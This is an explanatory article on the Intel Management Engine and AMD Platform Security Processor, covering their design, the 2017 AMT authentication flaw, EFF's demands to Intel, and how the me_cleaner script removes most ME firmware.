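# Campaigns to disable the Intel Management Engine and the AMD Platform Security Processor

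## What are the Intel Management Engine and the AMD Platform Security Processor?

The Intel Management Engine (ME) and the AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) are small computers inside the chips of desktops, laptops and servers. Each has its own processor core, memory and software, and works separately from the main processor, which runs Windows or Linux. Intel has put the ME into nearly all its chipsets since 2008, and AMD has put the PSP into most of its processors since about 2013. Both run only code that the vendor has signed, so a machine's owner cannot replace it. Free-software developers, privacy groups, security researchers and a few laptop makers have spent years trying to remove this software, switch it off, or persuade the vendors to publish it.

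### Firmware, flash chips and signatures

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that runs before and beneath the operating system. A PC's main firmware is the BIOS (UEFI in its modern form), which prepares the hardware when the PC is turned on and then starts the operating system. It is stored in a flash chip, a small rewritable memory on the motherboard that keeps its contents without power. The chipset connects the main processor to disks, USB ports, the network and the flash chip. On Intel machines since about 2009, the chipset has been a single part called the Platform Controller Hub.

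The ME's firmware shares the flash chip with the BIOS. A table at the start of the chip, the flash descriptor, divides it into regions and holds some hardware settings. *Intel ME*, by the reverse engineers Skochinsky and Corna, lists the regions that follow, which are for the BIOS, the ME, the Ethernet controller's settings and, from Intel's Skylake generation of 2015, the embedded controller. Skochinsky and Corna found it quite simple to read and rewrite the chip with an external programmer. Intel requires computer makers to lock the flash before sale, but the ME's designers did not rely on the lock. The Intel engineer Ruan explains in *Platform Embedded Security Technology Revealed* (2014) that their threat analysis assumed an attacker could reprogram the chip at will.

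A code signature protects the firmware. To sign firmware, the vendor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes, and processes that hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but creating a new one requires the private key. To prevent an attacker from substituting a different public key along with altered code, Intel builds the hash of the correct key into the ME's read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture.

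At power-on, the ROM program loads the start of the ME firmware and compares the public key that comes with it against the built-in hash. It then uses that key to verify the signature before running any of the firmware. The key is a 2048-bit RSA key in version 14 and a 3072-bit key in version 15, according to *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (2022), by Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues at Intel. Intel keeps the private keys in a secured facility and changes them with every major generation, so a chipset rejects Intel firmware from another generation. According to Ruan, for example, the 5 Series chipset loads version 6 of the firmware but refuses version 5.

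The BIOS region carries no such Intel signature, so it can hold coreboot, an open-source project that replaces a computer's main firmware. Libreboot, which Leah Rowe first released in December 2013, is a distribution of coreboot for a limited set of machines. Installing either one puts free code in the BIOS region but leaves Intel's closed code in the region beside it. Corna was experimenting with coreboot when he wondered why he needed the ME firmware at all.

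### Inside the Management Engine

Intel describes the ME as an embedded microcontroller that runs its own lightweight operating system. Intel has renamed it several times and now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). It has also used the names Server Platform Services (SPS) for the server version and Trusted Execution Engine (TXE) for the mobile version. The first version, in 2005, ran on a core inside a network controller. Intel moved the me into the northbridge, the half of the older two-chip chipset that handled memory, in 2006, and into the Platform Controller Hub with version 6.

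| Generation | Years | ME versions | Processor core | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2005–2008 | 1–5 | ARC | ThreadX |
| 2 | 2008–2015 | 6–10 | ARC | ThreadX |
| 3 | 2015 onwards | 11 and later | x86, derived from the Intel 486 | Modified MINIX |

The generations here follow Skochinsky and Corna. The first boundary is approximate, because their timeline dates version 6 to 2009. ARC is a family of processor cores for embedded devices, and ThreadX is a small commercial operating system for such devices. MINIX is a compact Unix-like system, best known for its use in university teaching.

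The 2015 change from ARC to x86 made the ME easier for outsiders to study. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* (2017), from the security company Positive Technologies, explains that the ARC instruction set had been unfamiliar and hard to analyse, whereas the x86 core let the company's researchers use the full range of existing tools. It also reports that the redesigned chipset contains three of these small x86 cores. Intel or a computer maker can leave two of them off, depending on the model, but the ME's core is always enabled.

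*Intel Management Engine Deep Dive*, by Bosch, lists 1.5 MB of internal memory, 128 KB of ROM and a cryptography hardware unit for version 11 of the ME. The operating system has processes, drivers and file systems much like those of a larger computer. The complete firmware does not fit into the internal memory, so the ME also uses some of the machine's main memory. On the Comet Lake platform, the BIOS reserves 8 to 32 MB for it. Gehler and colleagues treat this reserved memory as untrusted, and the ME encrypts whatever it moves there and checks it on return.

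### From remote administration to copy protection

The ME began as a tool for company IT departments, where technicians looking after thousands of PCs wanted to repair them remotely, even when the operating system had crashed. Older standards could already switch a machine on over the network (Wake-on-LAN, 1997) and send warnings to a central server (Alert on LAN, 1998). In 2004 Intel announced Active Management Technology (AMT), which needed a processor that kept working when the main one did not. The first release, in 2005, let an administrator attach a remote disk and a text console to the machine. Version 6 added full remote control of screen, keyboard and mouse.

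People often use the names ME and AMT interchangeably, which did little harm in the early years. Ruan defines the ME as the hardware together with its operating system, and AMT as one application that runs on it. Intel does not support AMT on consumer models, servers or its low-power Atom platforms, though most of them have the ME.

In 2007 Intel shipped the first ME variants without AMT. By then the engine also controlled fans and provided its first security feature, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM stores cryptographic keys and records which software a machine has started. Disk encryption commonly relies on it. The TPM used to be a separate chip. Intel's current version is firmware and meets Microsoft's requirements for Windows 10.

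Version 4.1 of the ME added anti-theft locking. If a laptop enrolled in a paid service was stolen, the service could send a "poison pill" that locked it. From version 7, the service could send the pill over a 3G modem if the laptop's maker had wired the modem directly to the chipset. The ME accepted only pills that Intel had signed. Intel removed the feature in version 10 and closed the service in 2015, so the claim that someone can lock any Intel PC over the air is out of date.

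Film and streaming companies had a different use for a processor that the PC's owner could not inspect. Under Intel's Protected Audio Video Path, the player program on the PC never holds the key to the film. Ruan goes through the sequence:

1. The player receives encrypted video and an encrypted content key from the provider's server, and passes the key to the ME.
2. The ME unlocks the content key with a private key unique to the device.
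3. The ME copies in the encrypted frames piece by piece, decrypts them and reads out the header information that the graphics processor needs.
4. The player gets back those headers alone and sends them, with the still encrypted frames, to the graphics processor.

Intel kept adding functions to the ME. Version 7.1, in 2011, could load small signed applets, at first for one-time passwords. The ME also took control of the clock generator, which sets the frequencies at which other parts of the machine run. Overclocking depends on this function. By 2014, according to Ruan, most applications on the engine were related to security. Skochinsky thinks it was logical for Intel to expand the ME because many of these jobs benefit from an isolated processor, and the chipset already contained one. The expansion also meant that buyers who had no use for remote administration got the engine anyway.

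### Boot Guard

For people who want to replace a computer's firmware, the most important of the later jobs is Boot Guard, which checks that the BIOS carries the computer maker's signature. The maker enables it before sale by burning its policy and the identity of its public key into chipset fuses that nobody can reset. From then on, whenever the machine starts, each piece of code authenticates the next.

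The ME and the main processor carry out Boot Guard together. In Bosch's reconstruction of the procedure for ME version 11, the ME reads the policy from the fuses and passes it to the main processor, which runs a small module of Intel code to verify the BIOS. The ME then reads the result, and it has a timer that can shut the machine down. The maker chooses the policy, and Gehler and colleagues note that Boot Guard does nothing unless the maker provisions it. Where a maker has enforced it, the machine rejects a copy of coreboot that the owner has compiled, even though the flash chip is rewritable. Bosch noted that anyone who could replace the ME's part of the procedure could also open such machines to other firmware.

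### What the engine can reach

Intel's engineers and outside researchers describe the ME's access very differently. Gehler and colleagues write in their white paper that it has "a limited number of interfaces", including the wired and wireless network controllers. In Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed*, a researcher writes that it has unrestricted access to memory and to hardware that contains user data.

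The ME reaches the machine's main memory through direct memory access (DMA), in which a dedicated circuit copies blocks of data without involving the main processor. The ME's core cannot address main memory itself, so it instructs a DMA circuit to copy a block into the engine's own memory, or back out. The circuit uses only physical addresses, Ruan adds, not the separate address spaces that an operating system gives to programs. To reach a particular program's data, code on the ME would first have to work out where in physical memory that data lay, which is laborious but would not stop a capable attacker.

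According to Skochinsky and Corna, the hardware blocks the ME from certain sensitive areas of memory, including the area where the BIOS keeps its most privileged code. As far as they know, the ME has no direct access to most other devices and needs help from firmware or drivers on the main system to use them. It can reach Intel's built-in graphics for copy protection, though probably not the picture on the screen. It can also present itself to the PC as a disk or a USB device, which is how remote administration works.

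Positive Technologies takes a broader view, arguing that the ME has access to almost all data on the computer because almost all traffic between the processor and external devices passes through the chipset. Much of this disagreement arises because Intel's engineers describe what the firmware is designed to do, while the researchers consider what an intruder could do by exploiting a flaw to run hostile code in its place. The two sides hardly disagree about main memory. The smaller question of which devices the ME can reach on its own remains partly open because Intel has published little about it.

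The ME has a hardware path to the Ethernet and wireless controllers, which it shares with the main system. To communicate over them, it also needs networking software, which is part of AMT in the firmware that Ruan describes. Without AMT, the ME lacks the software to respond to a remote administrator.

### Does it run when the computer is off?

Many accounts of the ME state that it always runs, even when the computer is off, as long as the machine has power. Skochinsky and Corna answer "yes, but it depends". The engine has power states of its own, separate from those of the PC:

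- In M0 the PC is on and the ME is fully functional.
- In M1, on older platforms, the PC is asleep and the ME works in part.
- In M3, on later platforms, the PC is asleep, hibernating or off, and the ME runs from a dedicated supply line on the motherboard.
- In M-Off the PC is asleep or off, and so is the ME.

Whether the ME runs in a switched-off machine therefore depends on whether the maker fitted the extra supply line and on how the firmware is set. Even then, after a configurable idle period (Ruan gives 30 seconds as an example), the engine either powers off or drops to a very slow clock until some event wakes it. In M3 the ME can use only its internal memory, not main memory. A business laptop with AMT switched on, plugged in and connected to a network, comes close to the popular description, since Intel advertises the ability to respond to an administrator without waking the rest of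 the system. There is much less reason to keep the engine awake in a home PC without AMT.

### AMD's Platform Security Processor

The PSP is an ARM core, from the family used in phones, and sits on the same piece of silicon as AMD's main processor cores. AMD now calls it the AMD Secure Processor. coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide* keeps the older name because more people know it, and most critics use it too. Like the ME, the PSP loads its firmware from the flash chip that holds the BIOS. AMD shares the full specification only under a non-disclosure agreement.

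With the Zen processors, which AMD calls Family 17h, the company changed the order in which a PC starts. On earlier machines the x86 cores, the ones that run the operating system, began executing the BIOS from flash, and the BIOS then set up main memory. On Zen the ARM core does this first. The developers of coreboot had to rework their code for it, and they document the sequence:

1. At power-on the PSP runs a boot program from its on-chip ROM. The x86 cores remain in reset.
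2. The PSP searches fixed addresses in the flash chip for a marker, which leads it to a table of AMD's firmware files.
3. It verifies the second-stage loader from that table against an AMD public key, and runs it.
4. Further AMD programs read the settings for the particular motherboard and initialise main memory.
5. They find the compressed BIOS in flash and unpack it into main memory.
6. The PSP releases the x86 processor from reset, and the processor begins to execute the BIOS.

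On Chromebooks, Google can insert its own program after the third step. This program runs on the PSP and checks the rewritable part of the firmware, a check the main processor would normally do. The PSP supports this only in certain models.

Once the machine is running, a small operating system on the PSP waits for commands. It provides a firmware TPM, verifies and loads the graphics unit's firmware, and helps the machine enter sleep. coreboot lists other files that come through the same table: firmware for power and clock management, firmware for motion and light sensors, a policy that keeps untrusted software out of sensitive areas, and a procedure for AMD to unlock a chip for debugging. The list contains no equivalent of AMT, the feature that first drew attention to Intel's engine. AMD also offers computer makers a counterpart to Boot Guard. The maker burns its own key into the processor,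 and the PSP then requires a BIOS signed by that maker.

### Why neither processor can be left out

The ME and the PSP do some jobs that owners can do without, such as supporting copy-protected video, but they also start the computer. A free-software project therefore cannot simply erase their firmware.

On AMD's Zen machines, main memory does not work and the x86 cores stay in reset until the PSP has run AMD's signed code. coreboot can supply the BIOS that the PSP unpacks, but a working image must still include AMD's files.

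The Intel ME became harder to disable in stages. According to the Libreboot project, users could disable versions before 6 by changing a couple of settings in the flash chip. From version 6, the firmware took over some of the hardware initialisation and power management. Libreboot's developers warned that if the ROM on such a machine finds no firmware with a valid Intel signature, the PC shuts down after 30 minutes.

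The dependence became stricter with version 11. According to Bosch, before the main processor executes its first instruction, the ME loads the Boot Guard configuration, sets up the clocks, has a separate power controller supply the processor with power, configures the connections inside the chipset and finally takes the processor out of reset. The power controller needs a firmware patch, and Gehler and colleagues state that the system cannot boot until the ME has applied it. The ME firmware's bring-up module (BUP) handles most of these steps. After analysing that module, Positive Technologies concluded that a PC with a 100 Series (2015) or later chipset is physically unable to start without valid ME firmware.

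## Why did people object, and what did they ask Intel to do?

Critics objected to the ME because PC owners cannot change its code, it can observe them, and the operating system cannot detect attacks on it. Free-software developers cared most about control of the code, privacy groups about surveillance, and security researchers about hidden flaws, though many critics used all three arguments. On 1 May 2017, Intel announced a serious flaw in AMT, the ME's remote-administration feature. The following week, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published four demands to Intel.

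### Control of the code

The Free Software Foundation calls software free if its users may run, study, change and share it. The ME's firmware does not qualify because the chipset will not run an altered version without Intel's signature. Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel's Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* quotes the founder of Libreboot, who called the engine a threat to "freedom, security, and privacy".

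Erica Portnoy and Peter Eckersley, who wrote the post for EFF, thought owners should decide which parts of the firmware their computers contain, but did not insist that all of it be free. Some people might want the modules for hardware-based authentication or for tracking a stolen laptop. Portnoy and Eckersley objected most strongly to the copy-protection module, which they thought worked against the user and should not be installed by default.

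Nobody disputes the facts behind this objection, since Intel's own documents describe the signature check. Intel's engineers see the check as a benefit. Gehler and colleagues argue that the engine can protect a user's digital assets in a way that programs on the main processor cannot, and the check that prevents owners from changing the firmware also blocks most malware. But owners cannot repair a flaw themselves. They depend on Intel to write the corrected firmware and on the computer's maker to distribute it. Tom's Hardware warned in 2017 that some makers might not distribute it for machines more than a few years old.

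### Surveillance

Libreboot's founder also claimed that the ME can read all open files, examine running programs, track key presses and capture the screen. EFF wrote that the ME has direct access to memory, the screen, the keyboard and the network. Both descriptions are right about main memory but probably overstate its direct access to the screen and some other devices.

An intruder who logs in to AMT can watch the screen and type, as a technician would. EFF points out in a footnote that he cannot read the computer's memory directly. To do that, he would have to run his own code on the ME, which is much harder.

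Portnoy and Eckersley objected that the engine could be used to spy on owners, and that its code was secret, so owners could not check how anyone was using it. They cited no case in which Intel or a government had used the engine to spy on an owner.

### Attacks that the operating system cannot see

Antivirus programs run on the main processor and depend on the operating system, so they cannot inspect the ME's internal memory. The blog post *Intel's "Management Engine"* (2017) collects several warnings about this. In January 2016, Brian Benchoff of the electronics site Hackaday wrote that the ME had no known flaws, but that anyone who took it over would control the computer. Ronald Minnich of Google worried about the amount of code on the ME, which included a web server, a file system and drivers for disks and USB. His team wanted to remove it.

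Alexander Tereshkin and Rafal Wojtczuk had already shown in 2009 that an attack was possible, when they presented "Introducing Ring-3 Rootkits" at the Black Hat security conference. A rootkit is malicious software that hides while it keeps control of a machine. x86 processors have privilege levels called rings, which run from 3 for ordinary programs to 0 for the core of the operating system. Researchers informally use negative numbers for anything more privileged, and "Ring-3" in the title means ring −3, their label for the ME.

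The attack used the part of main memory that the BIOS reserves for the engine. Ermolov and Goryachy (2017), in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, and Skochinsky and Corna explain how it worked:

1. The ME moved pages of code that it was not using out of its small internal memory and into the reserved region.
2. A bug in some older BIOSes left that region open to software on the main processor.
3. The attacker wrote his own code into a page there.
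4. The ME copied the page back and ran it.

Intel's signature did not prevent this, because the attacker left the signed firmware in the flash chip unchanged. The infection therefore disappeared at every restart, and the attacker had to repeat the procedure. Intel responded by adding the encryption and checks that now protect the region. Since version 6, the machine shuts down if a page has been altered.

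Patrick Stewin and Iurii Bystrov demonstrated another rootkit, DAGGER, in 2013, but it also worked only on the first generation of the engine. Stewin later proposed ways to detect attacks on main memory from separate hardware such as the ME. Skochinsky therefore listed the undetectable ME rootkit among the myths about the engine. The research still showed that a mistake in the BIOS could let an outsider run code on the ME, and that Intel protected the reserved memory only after someone exploited it.

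### The empty password

The May 2017 flaw, CVE-2017-5689, was much easier to exploit. Maksim Malyutin of the security company Embedi found it in mid-February while researching the ME's firmware. Embedi's paper *Silent Bob is Silent* (2017) traces it to a single line of the firmware code that handles network connections.

AMT has a small web server, which an administrator can open in an ordinary browser. The built-in administrator account uses digest authentication, a standard method that avoids sending the password itself over the network. A normal login has four steps:

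1. The browser requests a page. The server refuses and sends back a nonce, a value meant for one use.
2. The browser computes a hash from the username, the password, the nonce and some details of the request. It sends this hash, called the response, to the server.
3. The server works out what the response should be.
4. It compares the two hashes and opens the page if they match.

For the comparison, Intel's programmers used a standard function that takes two pieces of text and the number of characters to compare. They should have given it the length of the hash that the server had computed. Instead they gave it the length of the response that the visitor had sent. The visitor could therefore choose how many characters the server checked. A full response has 32 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, so the odds for someone guessing without the password were as follows:

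| Digits sent | Digits compared | Chance that a random guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 1 in 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 16 |
| 0 | 0 | Certain |

The function had nothing to compare, so it found no difference and reported a match. Embedi's researchers set up a small program between the browser and AMT to replace each response with an empty one. They could then use the normal administration pages as if they knew the password.

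Intel's advisory did not explain the error, but others soon worked it out. Tenable's *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability* describes how the company's researchers, who had seen a similar mistake in another product, sent only part of a correct hash and the server accepted it. They shortened the hash to one digit and then to nothing, and the login still worked.

### Which machines were exposed

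According to Tom's Hardware, the flaw affected firmware versions 6 to 11.6 on machines with Intel's AMT, Standard Manageability or Small Business Technology. The affected chips dated from 2008 to the Kaby Lake generation, which was current in 2017. Intel said its consumer chips were not affected.

A machine with AMT was exposed to attack over the network only if somebody had provisioned AMT, which means setting a password and making it listen for connections. EFF noted that computers commonly left the factory with AMT enabled but not provisioned. A company's technicians could provision it from a USB stick or during startup, and some makers arranged for this to happen remotely. Apple's Macs had the ME but not AMT.

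On business machines where AMT had not been provisioned, a user without administrator rights could exploit the same error if Windows was running Intel's Local Manageability Service. He could provision AMT with settings of his choice and then take complete control of the machine. Whether the service was present usually depended on the computer's maker.

An intruder with access to AMT could operate the keyboard, mouse and screen, restart the computer, change its BIOS settings, or start it from a disk image elsewhere on the network. Some of this was possible even while the PC was switched off, if it had power and a network connection. EFF added that an intruder could, with some work, steal disk-encryption passwords. It advised organisations to turn AMT off or install new firmware, but warned that a machine with AMT already off could still have been compromised, because an intruder might have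 disabled AMT before leaving.

The news site SemiAccurate claimed it had told Intel about the flaw more than five years earlier, but Intel did not confirm this. The US standards institute, NIST, lists CVE-2017-5689 in its vulnerability database as a flaw attackers are known to have exploited.

### An espionage group uses AMT

In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a group of hackers it called PLATINUM was using AMT without exploiting any flaw in it. The group mainly attacked strategic targets, which Threatpost lists as government and intelligence agencies, defence contractors and industries such as telecommunications. Its file-transfer tool had previously used Windows' normal network functions, but a new version used Serial-over-LAN, the AMT feature that gives an administrator a text console over the network.

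Serial-over-LAN traffic passes through the ME's own networking software, so a firewall on the infected PC cannot detect or block it. The channel works even if networking is turned off in Windows. Microsoft knew of no earlier malware that had misused the feature in this way.

The tool worked only if AMT was provisioned, and a session required a username and password. Microsoft did not know whether PLATINUM had stolen credentials or provisioned AMT itself, but either way the group must already have had administrator rights on the machine. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a handful of computers, all in organisations in Southeast Asia.

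This is good evidence that attackers value a channel hidden from the operating system, but weaker evidence that such a channel is undetectable. Microsoft said its own security product could recognise the behaviour on a Windows PC, and avoiding Windows does not by itself let traffic bypass a firewall elsewhere on the network.

Both 2017 cases concerned AMT, which most home computers lack and which businesses can turn off, so neither proves that an ME without AMT is dangerous. But EFF predicted that other modules could have flaws just as bad, and in November 2017 Intel disclosed flaws in the engine's own firmware. *Firmware Security Realizations*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware scanning, reports that the ME was still among the most common sources of critical vulnerabilities in a programme that had scanned more than 100 machines in use.

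### Is the engine a deliberate backdoor?

Some critics went further and called the ME a backdoor, a hidden way in that Intel had built on purpose, perhaps for the US National Security Agency. Igor Skochinsky examined this claim in December 2017 at 34C3, the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress in Germany, and thought a deliberate backdoor "pretty unlikely". He relied on public information and his own reverse engineering, had no special relationship with Intel, and warned that some of his conclusions might be wrong.

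Skochinsky's main reason was that the engine has an ordinary explanation, since it began as a tool for remote repair. He argued that a user who sees no purpose in it should not conclude that it has none.

He also pointed to the HAP bit, a hidden setting that makes recent versions of the engine halt after starting the hardware. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for customers evaluating a US government security programme. Skochinsky asked why the government would request a way to turn the engine off if it controlled Intel and had a backdoor in the ME. But an agency that knew of a backdoor would have good reason to close it on its own computers. The setting shows that some government buyers saw the engine as a risk, but not whether it contains a backdoor.

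Skochinsky had a stronger case against the claim that nobody can check the ME because its source code is secret. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler turns into binary code, the instructions that the processor runs. Anyone can obtain the ME's binary code from a flash chip or a firmware update, although extracting and understanding it takes a lot of time. Skochinsky thought it was better to audit the binary anyway, because that is what the hardware executes. An auditor who reads the source has to allow for whatever the compiler changed. The binary lacks the comments and names that programmers put in the source, but these can be misleading.

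Every publicly known flaw in the engine up to that point had been found without the source code. In 2010 Vassilios Ververis found a way around the authorisation in an earlier version of AMT by watching network traffic and trying out the documented setup procedures. Skochinsky said the empty-password flaw was found through the same kind of work, although Embedi's researchers also read the disassembled firmware. The flaws disclosed in November 2017 were found by analysing the binary code.

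This kind of auditing can find a flaw but cannot prove that no others exist, and it cannot always show whether a flaw was deliberate. Embedi's researchers had no doubt that the empty-password flaw was a programmer's mistake, and it looks like one, but someone who wanted a deniable backdoor could have written the same line. Nobody has published evidence of a deliberate backdoor in the ME, and Intel's commercial reasons for building it are well documented, so the backdoor charge is probably wrong. EFF's demands did not depend on that charge, because an accidental flaw in the ME can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

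### EFF's first demand: documentation

EFF asked Intel for clear documentation of the software modules that come preinstalled on the various versions of the ME, including which commands would list them and how other software could communicate with each one. A few days later, Intel corrected EFF on two points, saying that the ME was in the chipset, not on the processor die, and that the attack through the Windows service was a second consequence of the same flaw. EFF edited its post and said that its conclusions still stood. Tom's Hardware asked Intel whether it planned to address such concerns but had received no reply by the time it published.

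Some documentation already existed, including Ruan's 2014 book on the engine and Intel's public reference guide to AMT, which Embedi's researchers used as their starting point. Much else was unknown. Andrew Tanenbaum, who created MINIX, complained in a 2017 open letter that nobody at Intel had told him it was using his operating system in the ME.

Intel has since published much more. In their Black Hat talk *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, Intel researchers Hasarfaty and Moyal (2019) explained how version 12 starts, how its operating system separates programs and how it resists attacks. The white paper by Gehler and colleagues first appeared in September 2020, and its 2022 revision covers versions 14 to 16. Intel has also published technical papers on individual flaws. One covers CVE-2019-0090, a vulnerability in the hardware that controls access to the engine's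 memory (Intel, 2020), and another covers a weakness in a feature called Delayed Authentication Mode.

These documents give a good general account of the engine and are more current than anything available to a reader in 2017, but they provide only part of what EFF requested. Gehler and colleagues describe the types of module, with examples, and explain that messages between the main processor and the ME travel through two buffers, one for each direction. Their paper does not include a command reference or list the modules in each product.

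When they start, recent versions of the engine also compute hashes of their own code and of other firmware they load, and the BIOS can record these hashes in the machine's TPM. An administrator can use the record to detect that the firmware has changed, but not to find out what the code does.

### Auditability

EFF next demanded that Intel give its customers a way to audit the code for vulnerabilities, which EFF called impossible while the code remained secret. Skochinsky's examples show that "impossible" was too strong, but a company can hardly spend months reverse-engineering the engine before buying a thousand laptops.

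Intel has responded by doing more of the checking itself and hiring outsiders. Gehler and colleagues list external audits, code reviews by independent third parties, more internal teams that attack the product, and a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Hasarfaty and Moyal describe how Intel adapted fuzzing to the engine. Fuzzing feeds a program many malformed inputs to see which make it fail. The engineers built a version of the firmware that reported which code each input had reached, so the fuzzer could look for new paths. To use another tool, which detects memory errors, they had to test one program at a time because the tool made the code too large to fit in the engine's memory.

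According to Intel's security bulletin *IPAS* (2020), the company itself found 87% of the engine vulnerabilities it addressed in 2019, and the rest came through the bug bounty. The figure suggests that the internal work was productive, but it also reflects Intel's staff having access to source code that outsiders lack.

One part of the engine, its cryptographic hardware and driver, has been through a formal outside assessment. It received a level 1 certificate, the lowest of four levels, under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The module's public security policy (Intel, 2023), prepared by the testing company atsec, does not cover AMT or the rest of the firmware.

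Intel (2026) claims that its annual security reports have set the industry benchmark for transparency. The reviews it has commissioned probably make the engine safer, and even Positive Technologies, whose researchers have broken several of the engine's protections, calls the architecture highly reliable. But the reviews do not meet EFF's demand, because Intel chooses the reviewers and decides what to publish, and there is no sign that it has given ordinary customers access to the source code.

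### A supported way to disable the engine

The third demand was an official off switch. If that was impossible, EFF wanted users to be able to install a minimal firmware that the public could audit.

Three months later Positive Technologies published its discovery of the HAP bit, so Intel evidently had a way to halt most of the engine. Intel declined to offer it to the public. In a statement printed in The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017), the company said the changes had gone through only limited testing and were "not an officially supported configuration".

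In its later documents, Intel treats the engine as a permanent part of the machine. Gehler and colleagues call its role in starting the platform essential. That role does not explain why the engine has to keep running afterwards, and the HAP bit suggests that on many machines it does not need to.

Intel does let people turn off particular functions. Hasarfaty and Moyal list the options a computer's maker can set before sale, including whether the machine has business or consumer management features, the firmware TPM and Boot Guard. The end-user options they list all concern AMT: its network interface, two ways of provisioning it, and disk and console redirection. From version 15, Intel can also disable the AMT hardware in models sold without it.

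Intel's support staff have been less definite. The user Guywhoneedshelp asked on the company's community site what would happen if he disabled the ME on a 13th-generation Core i7. A technician replied that this was "a personal preference" and could be a good option for someone who used none of its features. The technician gave no method, and closed the thread without answering when the user asked which security features he would lose. The reply was not a statement of company policy, and as of 2026 Intel does not appear to have announced a supported way for ordinary owners to disable the ME.

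### A minimal image where the engine is needed

EFF accepted that some users would want functions that depend on the ME, such as Boot Guard. For them, it asked for nearly minimal firmware that performed only those functions and was again open to public audit. Alternatively, Intel could provide a supported way for users to build their own firmware and choose its modules.

Either option would need Intel's cooperation because of the signature check. Intel could sign a small public version or design chips that accept the owner's key. There is no indication that it has done either.

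Smaller versions of the firmware exist. Consumer PCs get one without AMT, and Gehler and colleagues report that the engine's internal memory ranges from 512 KB to 1,920 KB, depending on the applications a model supports. But Intel and the computer makers decide which version a machine gets, so a buyer who wants fewer functions has to choose a different product.

Intel has instead tried to limit the damage that any one module can do. Before version 12, an attacker who took over the bring-up module, which starts the hardware, could read the engine's stored secrets and create new programs on it with any privileges. Intel then removed the module's right to create programs and its access to the most important keys. In version 15 it also divided the engine's boot loader into separate parts, and only one small part keeps full privileges. These changes reduce the harm from a flaw, which was EFF's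 main security concern, but they leave the owner with the same modules as before.

In May 2017, the only option EFF could offer expert users was me_cleaner, an unofficial program that removes most of the ME's firmware. EFF warned that using it could leave a computer unable to start.

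## How does me_cleaner remove code from firmware that Intel has signed?

me_cleaner is a Python script that overwrites most of the ME firmware and keeps only the few modules that start the hardware. Its users call this neutering the ME. The script does not alter the code that remains, so Intel's signature on that code stays valid. In September 2016 the security researcher Trammell Hudson discovered that a laptop could keep working after such deletions. Nicola Corna, then an engineering student in Milan, wrote the script that automates them.

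### The 30-minute shutdown

On machines with ME versions 1 to 5, owners can remove the firmware completely after disabling the engine in the flash descriptor, as coreboot's *Lenovo X200 / T400 / T500 / X301 / X61 common* explains for several old ThinkPads.

Accounts differ on why PCs with ME version 6 or later shut down after 30 minutes without valid ME firmware. In *Experiments with disabling the ME on Sandybridge x230* (2016), a coreboot mailing list discussion, the developer Peter Stuge explained that the engine treats a failed signature check as a sign that the PC is broken and lets it run for a while so that somebody can repair it. In *me_cleaner*, the introduction to his script, Corna thinks Intel was probably trying to enforce its anti-theft service, since a thief could otherwise erase the firmware that locked the laptop.

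Hudson (2016) found a setting that fits both explanations. Intel's configuration options include an "Anti-theft BIOS Recovery Timer", which allows 30 minutes for rewriting the firmware of a stolen machine before it powers down. Lenovo had left the timer off in the firmware Hudson was examining, so he wondered whether the shutdown was optional.

Newer machines cannot start at all without ME firmware, according to the documentation of Dasharo, a firmware distribution based on coreboot.

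### What Hudson could erase

On 12 September 2016, Hudson erased the first 4 KB of the ME region, which contain a table of the region's contents, on a ThinkPad X230 on which he had installed coreboot. coreboot warned that the ME had bad firmware, but Linux started normally. The laptop was still running several hours later, and it could sleep and wake. When Hudson erased the whole region, about 5 MB, the laptop did not start. It worked again after he restored the original firmware.

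The laptop therefore needed something in those 5 MB, but not the table. Stuge doubted that Hudson could keep the engine from interfering with the system and recommended Ruan's book. Hudson carried on with a binary search, in which he erased part of the firmware, tested whether the laptop started, and used the result to decide what to erase next.

Three days later Hudson had narrowed the required firmware down to a single 512 KB partition called FTPR, probably short for "Factory Partition and Recovery". He could remove everything else, including the engine's networking software and the modules for copy-protected video, and he gave 3 MB of the freed space to coreboot. By 19 September he had also overwritten seven of the twelve modules inside FTPR, and the engine still initialised the laptop correctly.

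Hudson hoped that an ME without its network driver would be safe from outsiders, and that the ROM inside the chip, which he could not erase, contained no backdoors. His experiment could not determine whether the ROM had any, but it showed that the ME needed far less code to start a PC than Intel installed.

### From an experiment to a program

Corna and his friend Federico Izzo read Hudson's messages and tried the same thing on two ThinkPad X220s and an older X201. Corna reported in *More experiments with disabling the ME* (2016) that the X220s worked with FTPR alone and did not shut down after 30 minutes. The X201 no longer started, and they could not investigate further because its flash chip was already failing. Later versions of the script do work on that generation.

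They also tried to remove FTPR. They wrote a table with no entries, a table with a wrong checksum, and an entry for FTPR that pointed to an empty area. They also set the engine's share of main memory to zero. Each attempt bricked the laptop, meaning it would not start until they rewrote the flash chip.

Both men were puzzled that a machine could find FTPR after they had erased the table that gives its position. Corna suspected that the chipset held a backup table. Hudson thought it might instead use a fixed address or search the flash chip for a marker. Hudson had by then successfully repeated his experiment on a Skylake laptop processor, which has the redesigned version of the engine, with an x86 processor and a different operating system.

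Corna attached a short Python script to his report so that others could test the method without editing the firmware by hand. The script grew into me_cleaner, and the coreboot project keeps a copy among its tools.

### How the script edits the firmware

The ME region begins with the firmware partition table (FPT). Each entry in the table gives the name, position and size of a partition, and a partition that contains code is divided into modules. Version 1.2 of the script, in coreboot's *me_cleaner*, works through this structure from the outside in:

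1. It finds the ME region through the flash descriptor and reads the partition table.
2. It overwrites every partition except FTPR with the byte FF, which is the value of blank flash memory.
3. It writes a new table with FTPR as the only entry and corrects the table's checksum.
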